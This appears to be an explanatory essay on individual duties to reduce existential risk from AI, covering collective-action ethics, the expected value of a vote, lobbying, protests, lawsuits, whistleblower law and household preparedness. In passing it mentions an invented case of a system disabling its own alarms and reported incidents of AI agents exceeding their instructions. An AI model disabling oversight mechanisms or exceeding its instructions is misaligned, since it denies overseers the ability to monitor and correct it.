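Fanciullo argues in *What is the point of helping?* that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, so people may never have the kind of reason to help that it describes. Nefsky's view also leaves it unclear how much a given act of helping counts. A volunteer with one free evening should presumably spend it on a close race rather than a landslide. Expected value explains why, but if a vote can help without any real chance of being decisive, the closeness of the race seems not to matter.

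### Obligations that people share

Björnsson's *On individual and shared obligations* starts from activists' belief that we can solve a problem together, that we therefore have an obligation to solve it, and that each of us ought to help, at least when success is likely enough. One difficulty with this reasoning is that no individual can do much. Another is that "we" are a scattered crowd with no means of making decisions, and such a crowd hardly seems able to have obligations.

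Björnsson starts from an account of blame, on which people are to blame for something bad when it happens because they cared less than morality can demand of them. Their obligations are therefore the important things they would be sure to do if they cared enough. Although a crowd cannot itself care about anything, its members can, and they can share an obligation to achieve what would follow if all of them cared as they should.

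In *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher uses a real accident to defend a similar view. Ten passers-by find a motorcyclist trapped under a burning car that none of them can lift alone. No single passer-by can have a duty to lift it, yet it would be strange if nobody had a duty to save him. She concludes that they hold the duty jointly. Each should ask what they can best do together and then do her part, instead of asking only what she can best do given how the others will behave. In *We need to rethink our moral obligations to create a better world* (2018), she applies the same reasoning to people's use of antibiotics.

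Kagan doubts that group duties settle much, because each person is only a member of the group. It is unclear whether members inherit its duties, or what they should do when an inherited duty conflicts with one of their own. The problem is most serious when the others do nothing. For example, a passer-by who struggles with the car alone would do better to call an ambulance.

Schwenkenbecher also assumes that everyone at the accident can see both the danger and what to do about it. But experts disagree about how large the risk from advanced AI is and what would reduce it, so caring enough would not by itself lead everyone to the same policy. Björnsson sets out to show only that the activist's view makes sense, not that it is correct.

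### A duty to make institutions act

Sinnott-Armstrong and Budolfson both think that citizens have a political duty. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that if the government neglects an unsafe bridge, citizens should press the government to repair it, but do not have to fill in the cracks themselves.

Budolfson compares people facing climate change to runners in a stampede, each of whom holds a button. Once more than half of them have pressed it, a device will stop the whole crowd painlessly. Anyone who stops running before then will be trampled to death. Each runner must therefore press the button but may keep running in the meantime. Supporting a good climate policy is like pressing the button, and giving up one's car while nobody else does is like stopping.

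This view suits existential risk, since much depends on powers that only states have. But university course notes on *It's Not My Fault* point out that one letter to a legislator is about as unlikely to change climate policy as one Sunday drive is to change the climate. If futility excuses the drive, it seems to excuse political inaction too.

Budolfson can answer that pressing the button requires almost no sacrifice, and his principle excuses people only from significant ones. That is enough to support a duty to vote, but a duty to give up one's job to campaign would depend on evidence that campaigning works.

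### One event instead of many small harms

Every tonne of carbon emitted adds to the total, whereas a global AI takeover would be a single event. This difference affects the arguments about whether one person can have a duty to reduce the risk.

A climate campaign that misses its target can still prevent some warming. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (2023) similarly notes that helping one poor child get an education may transform that child's life, even though poverty remains a huge problem. Efforts to reduce existential risk have no such partial successes. An effort to prevent extinction lowers its probability, and if extinction never happens, nobody will know whether the effort was the reason.

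Most people also bear less responsibility for existential risks than for climate change. Part of the case for cutting one's emissions is that people should not harm others for their own benefit. An ordinary voter does not train frontier AI models or keep nuclear weapons, so her duty would mainly be to help prevent a danger that others created. On many moral views, people who could help prevent a harm have weaker duties than those causing it. Kasirzadeh's accumulative route to catastrophe, through many lesser harms, is closer to the climate case.

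However, the excuse that others are not cooperating is weaker for AI than in the Kansas story, where everyone has to turn up and the traveller knows that they will not. Nobody knows how many people it would take to make AI safe, but a few thousand engineers, officials and legislators might be enough, so they could succeed even if everybody else did nothing. The outcome also depends on thresholds, such as whether a bill gets enough votes to pass, which makes the case more like Kagan's butcher than his torture machine.

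### What one vote is worth

In a hypothetical American presidential election, one candidate would adopt a policy that cuts the risk of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. The catastrophe would kill 5 billion people. The candidates are otherwise equally good.

The estimate of the chance of casting the deciding vote comes from Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*. A week before the 2008 US presidential election, they used polls to estimate the chance that a voter's state would be necessary to win the electoral college, then multiplied it by the chance that the state's vote would be tied if the state was necessary. The average result was 1 in 60 million.

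If the candidate wins, the policy saves 5 billion ÷ 10,000 = 500,000 lives in expectation, so one vote saves 500,000 ÷ 60 million, or about 0.008 lives. A catastrophe of this size would give the voter a 5/9 chance of dying, as in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, so her vote lowers her own risk of death by only about 1 in a trillion. The table shows these benefits in dollars, at $11.8 million per statistical life.

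| Whose lives count | Lives saved by one vote, in expectation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The voter's own | 0.0000000000009 | A thousandth of a cent |
| All 330 million Americans | 0.0003 | $3,600 |
| Everyone in the world | 0.008 | $98,000 |

The chance of deciding the election is the same in every row, and only the number of people who benefit changes. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Toby Ord explains that the total value of a better government grows with the number of citizens, while the chance of deciding an election falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters. These effects roughly cancel, so voting can be worth an hour of someone's time in a country of any size.

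Ord also argues that the chance of a decisive vote cannot be much below 1 divided by the number of voters, unless the result is a foregone conclusion. He assumes only that the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak. Budolfson's objection about slack still applies to one-sided contests. Gelman and colleagues put the chance at about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote was most likely to matter in 2008, including New Mexico and Virginia. That chance would raise the vote's value to 0.05 lives.

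The gap between the rows shows that voting does almost nothing to protect the voter but may do enough good for other people to justify the effort. A citizen who says that voting isn't worth her time may be right about her own interests and still have a duty to vote. Positive expected value isn't enough to create a duty, since many good deeds are optional. But if people ought to do others a substantial good when it takes an hour, they ought to vote in this example.

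### Very small chances

The chance that this vote both decides the election and prevents the catastrophe is 1 in 600 billion, and most people ignore much larger chances every day. Nefsky thinks that some chances are so small that, for all practical purposes, the act will not make a difference.

Ignoring a small chance is harder to defend when millions of people face the same choice. If every supporter of the policy treated her chance of making a difference as zero and stayed at home, the policy would lose. Much of the improbability also comes from the policy itself, which would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe if it passed. Governments routinely pay to reduce risks of that size.

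The objection is stronger when someone multiplies a tiny, invented probability by an enormous benefit, because almost any demand can then seem justified. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, argues that expected value cannot solve some triggering cases because they involve infinities. The voting example avoids the worst of these problems because it counts a finite number of deaths and takes its 1 in 60 million chance from polling data. Its weakest input is the assumed cut in risk, as it was in the case for government spending.

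### Not knowing which policy lowers the risk

The example also assumes that the voter knows which candidate has the better policy. Suppose instead that she thinks the policy will lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points with probability p and otherwise raise it by the same amount. Her vote then saves an expected 0.008 × (2p − 1) lives. If she is 60% confident, that is about 0.0016 lives. At 50% the expected value is zero, and below that she should vote for the other candidate.

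Safety measures can backfire. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* gives the example of technology for deflecting asteroids. Ord and others worry that the same technology, used for mining or war, would be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it.

Uncertainty about which candidate would reduce the risk is a more serious problem than the small chance that one vote decides the election, because it means the estimated value of a vote can turn negative. It also suggests that a citizen's duty begins with finding out what the candidates propose. If she were 50% confident in her choice, her vote would have no expected benefit, but an evening's reading that raised her confidence to 60% would make it worth casting.

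### When high risk makes prevention less valuable

Thorstad argues that reducing existential risk often matters less when the risk is higher. In his simplest model, each century of human life has the same value v, and humanity faces the same risk r of extinction in every century. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, but if the risk is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

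An action that lowers this century's risk by f without changing later risks is worth fv/r, where v is the value of a century of human life and r is the risk per century before the action. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth half a century of human life if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only six months if it is 20%, because people who escape one catastrophe will probably soon meet another. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying every day. She should do all she can to survive if the danger will last only a weekend, but if it will last a year, she is almost certain to die whatever she does, and may do better to enjoy the time she has.

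Prevention becomes very valuable again if humanity is passing through what Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall sharply. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of human life, for an action that removes a tenth of this century's 20% risk.

| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
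|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad finds little reason to expect such a rapid fall. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser, but they do not explain how wisdom would cut the risk so far and so fast. Settling other planets would mostly protect people against natural disasters, which Ord thinks have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity's prospects in the next century. Economists have suggested that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that new technology drives most of the risk, and that societies may not spend their money wisely.

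In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single controller able to manage every other risk. This leaves a large gap in his argument, since AI is also the biggest danger on Ord's list. Someone who expects humanity either to lose control of AI this century or to be much safer afterwards can accept Thorstad's mathematics and still think prevention is extremely valuable.

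Thorstad's argument mostly doesn't apply to the voting example, because the example counts only the 5 billion people whom the catastrophe would kill. He accepts that his models are only a weak objection to measures that are worth their cost for people alive today. His argument matters more to someone who bases her duty on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. If the danger is high and will remain so, she may do more good by helping poor people now.

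### Cost, knowledge and position

The more an act demands of someone, the better its chances of success must be before they have a duty to perform it. Francis (2020), in *Responsibility for Climate Change*, describes someone choosing between an ordinary taxi and a low-emission one that costs a pound more. He accepts that the ordinary taxi does some expected harm, but thinks the passenger's saving probably outweighs it. The expected benefit of voting in a close election can easily outweigh the loss of an hour. Campaigning without pay for a year, for a policy that may be mistaken, usually won't do enough expected good to outweigh the sacrifice, though someone may still choose to do it.

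On Björnsson's account, blame depends partly on what people know, so ignorance can excuse them. But failing to notice a danger can itself result from not caring enough. Ignorance is a good excuse for a voter who has never come across the evidence on AI risk, but not for a legislator who votes on AI rules without reading that evidence.

Whether a person has this duty can depend most on their position. In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks argues that people have a duty to contribute only if the prospect of success is good enough and they can raise its probability to an appropriate extent. Most citizens can raise it very little. The engineer in the invented blackout case, who saw the system disable its alarms, could do far more. Suppose the fault had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 200,000 people, and a report to the regulator had a 1 in 20 chance of stopping the release. Her report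 would save ten lives in expectation, 1,200 times as many as the vote. It would therefore not be futile, though she might lose her job for making it.

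## What private citizens can do and whether it works

Whether private citizens have a duty to do more than vote depends largely on whether their efforts work. Citizens can vote, lobby and protest to press governments to act. They can also ask a court to restrain a company, work on the problem themselves or pay others to do so, and demand a say in how much risk is acceptable. Most of the good evidence on what works comes from other causes, such as tax protests and nuclear disarmament. There is much more evidence that the AI campaigns of 2026 gained attention than that they changed laws or companies' conduct.

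### Voting and lobbying

The value of a vote depends on whether governments do what voters want. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes in US policy that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people richer than 90% of the population, and counted the powerful interest groups on each side. They checked whether the government made the change within four years.

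Gilens and Page included all three influences in one statistical model. Moving the richer group from no support to full support raised the predicted chance that a policy would be adopted by 76 percentage points, and the same move among interest groups raised it by 56. The figure for people on middle incomes was 3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Critics think Gilens and Page understate ordinary people's influence. Omar Bashir, in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), objected that their model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes and does a poor job of separating the influence of the middle class from that of the rich, who usually want the same thing. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals in the study. The rich got their way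 on 53% of those and the middle class on 47%. Gilens and Page can answer that ordinary people are not exercising influence when they get what they want because richer people also want it.

The dispute matters less for existential risk than for taxes, because a catastrophe would kill rich and poor alike. The finding that policy is hard to change is more relevant. Even when 80% of the public favoured a new policy, the government adopted it only 43% of the time. Widespread worry about AI is therefore weak evidence that a law will pass.

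There is experimental evidence that contacting legislators directly can influence their votes. In the experiment reported in *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015), constituents who supported a bill against bullying in schools phoned randomly chosen Michigan legislators. The calls made those legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Few lobbyists oppose measures against bullying, so the effect would probably be smaller for a bill that threatened a large industry. Still, the result is evidence against the complaint that a message to a legislator is as futile as giving up one Sunday drive.

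### The British campaign to ban superintelligence

The campaign group ControlAI has tried lobbying on a larger scale in Britain. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, it began with no contacts in Parliament and tried to win over members one at a time. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked ControlAI for its support when he opened a House of Lords debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Volunteers can also help with parliamentary debates. The MP who opened a debate on AI safety the month before thanked two people from PauseAI, a protest group, for helping to prepare it.

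In March, ControlAI helped the Labour MP Alex Sobel draft an amendment that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties backed it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. ControlAI also wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would prohibit anyone in the UK from developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence. Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows an MP outside the government to make a short speech in favour of a new law.

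More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the ban, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). They also wanted him to seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The government refused to back the bill, but Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that it was considering narrower measures.

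MPs were due to debate the bill's principles at its second reading on 13 November, but it did not come up. Sobel's bill is not among the 22 private members' bills that UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists for that day, or the 28 that UK Parliament listed for 4 December. Even the bill listed first on 13 November, on second homes, stalled, and its sponsor blamed ministers, according to ABC Money's *Second-home planning bill stalls at second reading* (2026).

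Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). MPs often introduce them to draw attention to an issue, and by that standard this one did well. On 19 November, the Commons chamber was due to hold its first debate on regulating advanced AI, led by the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). On 30 November, Burnham called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI, promised to put the subject at the top of the G20 agenda, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

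The G20 promise is close to what the 70 parliamentarians requested, but ControlAI can't claim all the credit. The day before Sobel introduced his bill, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the government was responding to a summer of incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions. Burnham cited a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also pointed to a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Campaigners probably made it easier for him to respond to these events with a diplomatic proposal. But they have not obtained the ban, and neither a committee nor a speech requires companies to do anything.

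### The American bill and the midterm elections

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a similar ban in September. Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both the House and Senate versions are still in committee. They will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

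They will do so in a friendlier Congress, because the Democrats won both houses in November's midterm elections. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, says AI became a prominent issue and candidates of both parties campaigned on it, mostly over jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI decided few races, but that campaign groups favouring safety did well and the industry's did badly. It considers strong AI legislation much more likely now. President Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses.

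Voters in about 45 communities decided on measures concerning data centres, and about 33 communities passed restrictions, according to a count Landes cites in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The voters were mainly worried about bills, noise and strain on the power grid. Their votes probably did little to reduce existential risk, because a developer refused by one town may just build in another.

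Modest bills have moved faster than bans. In May the Illinois Senate voted 52 to 5 for a bill that would require large developers to publish safety plans, hire outside auditors and report catastrophic risks. NPR Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) notes that industry lobbyists wanted a common standard across states, and that OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour. Safety groups also argued for the bill, but unlike the Sanders bill, it had the organised support that Gilens and Page found to help policies pass.

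### Protest

Measuring what a protest achieves is difficult because the biggest crowds gather where a cause is already popular. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2013) addressed this problem by studying the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held across the United States on 15 April 2009. The paper compared counties where it rained that day with counties that had been equally likely to get rain but stayed dry, because rain kept people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics.

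Where it did not rain on the day of the rallies, the local movement became stronger, more people voted Republican in 2010, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. The economists estimated that each additional protester produced seven to fourteen more Republican votes.

Rain falls on whole regions, so neighbouring counties are not independent tests, and the uncertainty may be larger than it looks. The Tea Party also had a major party ready to adopt its demands. Protesters against advanced AI have sympathisers in several parties but have not won over any party as a whole.

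The nuclear freeze campaign is a closer precedent, because it concerned a danger to the whole world that few people could control. In 1980 the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York on 12 June 1982, and that autumn voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it. The House of Representatives passed a weakened resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected it and the freeze never happened. President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984.

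Historians disagree about what the movement achieved. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), gives it much of the credit for Reagan's turn towards arms control. He shows that officials feared it would make them lose both the funds for new missiles and the 1984 election. Reagan began saying in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), argues more narrowly that activists got the administration to start negotiating sooner than it had intended.

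Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) traces Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons to long before the campaign. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles also needed a Soviet leader willing to sign it, and Mikhail Gorbachev did not take office until 1985, when the movement was already fading. The safest claim seems to be Knopf's, that the movement changed when Reagan negotiated and how he talked about nuclear war but did not get the policy it asked for. Those changes may have mattered a good deal once Gorbachev arrived.

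### Changing people's minds

Campaigners also hope to persuade people who have not thought much about the subject. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard University. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys, taken before and after the event, that asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

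The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. That makes the change look bigger than it was, because the average rose by only about 6 percentage points and 61% of people gave the same answer twice. Those who knew least beforehand moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Unchanged | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
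| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93% of them agreed before it began that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only 89 of about 180 attendees completed both surveys, and the two men who reported the result were the speaker and the moderator. The study had no comparison group and no later survey to check whether the change lasted. Nobody measured whether attendees later wrote a letter or gave money. The survey is therefore evidence only that an hour-long argument can shift newcomers' opinions slightly on the same evening.

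### Lawsuits

A lawsuit, unlike a petition, can lead to a court order that makes a company stop. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity.

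This route avoids a problem seen in the Swiss climate case, where individuals failed because the danger did not affect them intensely enough. Under Californian law, the plaintiff must have lost money or property through the unfair practice. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held, in the California Medical Association's case against the insurer Aetna, that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff and funds to counter the practice. A nonprofit that has spent money responding to AI risk might therefore be allowed to sue.

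Winning would be much harder. The groups would have to persuade a judge that building a legal product is unfair because of a disaster that has not happened, and that a court rather than a legislature should halt an industry. The executives' warnings help show that the companies foresaw the danger, but they do not show that it is likely. The complaint has brought publicity and could force the companies to disclose internal documents if the case gets far enough. It does not restrain them unless a judge grants an injunction.

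### Donations and careers

Private money can pay for expertise that governments lack when they need it. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, funded a Harvard study of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons. Ashton Carter, who co-wrote the study, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that November. Within weeks Congress approved up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle the weapons, and the programme went on to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. The grant was tiny compared with what followed. But Nunn was already pursuing the idea, and people remember this grant because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of what the average donation achieves.

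Donations to politicians can help citizens get meetings with senior officials. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman helped a campaign group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the request described the attendees as donors rather than only as constituents. This helps donors who care about existential risk, but also AI companies with far more to give.

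People can contribute more hours through their careers than in any other way. The careers charity 80,000 Hours takes its name from 40 years of 50 weeks at 40 hours a week. But someone who takes a job adds the difference between her work and that of the person who would otherwise have had it. If she is 10% better than the next applicant, her 40 years in the job add the equivalent of four years of that applicant's work, plus whatever good the applicant does elsewhere.

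A private citizen who tries to reduce the risk may also increase it. The founders of OpenAI said in 2015 that they wanted AI to benefit humanity as a whole, and several of its staff later left to start Anthropic because they wanted more attention to safety. Both companies now build some of the most capable models. Their founders may have made the technology safer, but they share causal responsibility for how fast it has developed.

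### Deciding how much risk to accept

All these methods leave the decision to somebody else. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the public should help decide which risks to run. They criticize the dominance of existential risk studies by a small group of researchers, many of whom hope for a technologically advanced future with a vast population. They say that most of humanity does not share this ideal, so it should not determine which dangers count or what sacrifices are worth making to avoid them. They also fear that talk of extinction could help governments justify emergency powers, and see democratic control as a safeguard.

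The first atomic bomb test illustrates this concern. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people alive, that chance equals about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton's limit may have been sensible, but hardly anyone outside the project knew that one had to be chosen.

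A citizens' assembly is one way to involve people in such choices. Organisers choose members by lot, so that the group roughly resembles the population, and give them weeks or months to hear experts and agree on recommendations. In Ireland, 99 citizens considered the constitutional ban on abortion and recommended replacing it. Voters did so in a 2018 referendum, with 66% in favour. France chose 150 people in 2019 to propose climate policies, and President Macron promised to pass their proposals on unfiltered. The resulting law was much weaker than the proposals, and the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

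The Irish assembly had a clear route to a binding vote, while the French one depended on a president's goodwill. An assembly on AI would need a route like Ireland's. Unlike either of those assemblies, it would also have to work with expert risk estimates that differ by a factor of ten. Its members could decide what level of risk they would tolerate, but they couldn't establish what the risk is. A hundred people in one country also can't consent on behalf of everyone else who would die. Cremer and Kemp's argument is still strong against the present arrangement, in which a few executives make that choice for the whole world without consulting anyone.

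### People in special positions

Almost everything a private citizen can do works only if many other people do it too. Occasionally one person's decision has been enough, or nearly enough. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships were dropping practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be travelling on B-59 and helped calm him down. Other Soviet officers have disputed how close Savitsky came to firing.

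On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when satellite data indicated five incoming American missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, because five seemed far too few for a real attack and ground radar had not confirmed them. Sunlight on high clouds had set off the warning.

Petrov could not launch anything himself. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, argues in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983? It's complicated* (2022) that Soviet commanders would have wanted more confirmation before striking back. Suppose he is right, and a different report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a war that would have killed five billion people. Petrov's judgement then saved 500,000 lives in expectation, equivalent to 60 million votes in the election example. Neither man had joined the navy or the air-defence forces to prevent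 a catastrophe, and a different officer on either day might have decided otherwise.

Employees of AI companies are the nearest equivalent today, and some have already changed a company's behaviour. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them and said it would not take back their shares. In 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. His warning drew wide attention, but it did not identify a specific fault that a regulator could act on.

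Since January 2026, a Californian law, SB 53, has barred developers of frontier AI from punishing or silencing employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. The largest developers must also let staff report anonymously and give them monthly updates on their reports.

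The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and it does not cover going to a journalist. The engineer in the blackout case would be protected if her job were to test the system for safety at a frontier developer in California, but not if she had noticed the disabled alarms while working on something else. Since August 2026, the European Union has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It also protects those who go public if the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent.

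## What households can prepare for

If citizens prevent a catastrophe by voting or campaigning against a risk, everyone benefits. They can also protect their own households, for example by storing water, without anyone else's cooperation. Stored water is a private good, because the people who pay for it are the ones who drink it, so the free-rider problem mostly disappears. Even so, few people prepare, and their supplies would help far more in a power cut than against an AI that had escaped human control.

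### What governments ask of people

Sweden asks more of households than most countries do. In late 2024, it mailed the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency's booklet *In case of crisis or war* (2024) to 5.2 million households in two weeks. The agency wants most people to be able to manage on their own for at least a week. Its list of supplies includes three litres of water per person per day, food that needs little cooking, warm clothes, a battery or wind-up radio and enough cash for a week. The booklet also explains sirens, shelters and how to stop bleeding. Its page on infectious disease is very short and gives little guidance beyond following official information and advice.

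Finland's guidance sets a lower target of 72 hours. The European Commission adopted the same figure in its March 2025 preparedness strategy, which calls preparedness "a collective responsibility". The Commission published guidelines on 3 November 2026. According to Fakti.bg's *EC* (2026), they are not binding and let each country decide what an emergency kit should contain.

Britain launched a website called Prepare in May 2024 and replaced it in October 2026 with a three-year campaign, Be Ready. Its checklist includes three days of bottled water and food, a torch, a radio, cash and copies of important documents. The National's *UK government advises stockpiling water and food* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Prime Minister Burnham had delayed the launch because it might seem too pessimistic a start to his premiership.

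Since the 1960s, Swiss law has required people who build homes to include a shelter or pay towards public ones. Switzerland now has about nine million shelter places, roughly one for every resident. Sweden has places for about two-thirds of its population and Finland for about 85%, while Britain has no public shelter network.

### How many people comply

Surveys give very different impressions of how ready people are:

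| Survey | Consider themselves prepared | Say they have three days' water |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2025 | 54% | 35% |
| United Kingdom, 2026 | 13% | 37% |
| Ten cities, mostly in northern and eastern Europe, 2026 | 8% | 31% |

The Finnish figures come from the Finnish National Rescue Association's *Emergency preparedness and crisis resilience of households 2025*, the British ones from the Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026*, and those for the ten cities from a University of Latvia study described in Flash.gr's *Έκτακτες κρίσεις*. Wording probably explains much of the gap in the first column. Finns judged their food supplies against the 72-hour recommendation, while Britons said whether they felt "largely or totally" prepared for an emergency. The figures for water look similar across the three populations.

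Even the water figures are probably too high. The Cabinet Office also asked its 10,791 respondents how many litres of bottled water they had at home, and divided each answer by household size. Only 4% had enough for three days, and 82% had less than one day's supply. If Finns overestimate their stocks in the same way, far fewer than a third could last 72 hours without running water.

People also seem to overstate their interest in the advice. In the British survey, 14% said they had visited the Prepare website, which would be more than seven million adults. In Parallel Parliament's *Emergencies* (2025), the security minister, Dan Jarvis, reported 327,555 British users in the site's first 17 months. The counter may have missed some visitors, and the survey took place a few months later, but neither is likely to explain a twentyfold difference.

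Advice may still work if a government persists with it. The share of Finns who thought they met the recommendation fell from 41% in 2021 to 35% in 2023, then rose to 54%. Finns also get regular practice, since storms cut power for several days in many areas, according to Vattenfall's *Why Finland stands strong when crisis strikes*. In Britain, 29% of people said a lack of money might stop them from preparing further, 25% did not want to throw away expired products, and 19% found the subject too worrying to think about.

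### A long power failure

Household supplies are most useful in a power failure, because the dangers are cold, thirst and lack of medicine, and help usually arrives within days. The winter storm of February 2021 left millions of people without electricity, and Texas attributed 246 deaths to it, 161 of them from cold. The Swedish agency recommends blankets, sleeping bags and keeping a single room warm, which might have saved some of those who died.

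Carbon monoxide killed another 19, typically after people ran generators or burned fuel indoors. A household that buys a gas heater without knowing how to ventilate the room can therefore be worse off than one that buys nothing. The Swedish booklet includes a warning to open a window.

### Nuclear fallout

Stored supplies won't protect a family close to a nuclear explosion. Further away, the main danger is fallout, radioactive dust that drifts down over the following hours. Shelter helps a great deal there because the radiation fades quickly. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion.

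Suppose fallout reaches a town one hour after a nuclear explosion and exposes anyone outdoors to 2 sieverts an hour. The rate drops to 0.2 sieverts an hour seven hours after the explosion and to 0.02 after 49 hours. Someone who spent those two days outside would receive about 5.4 sieverts and would probably die, since about 4 sieverts over a short time kills roughly half of those who get no treatment. Someone in a basement that blocks 90% of the radiation would receive 0.54 sieverts, which would raise their risk of cancer but almost certainly not kill them within weeks.

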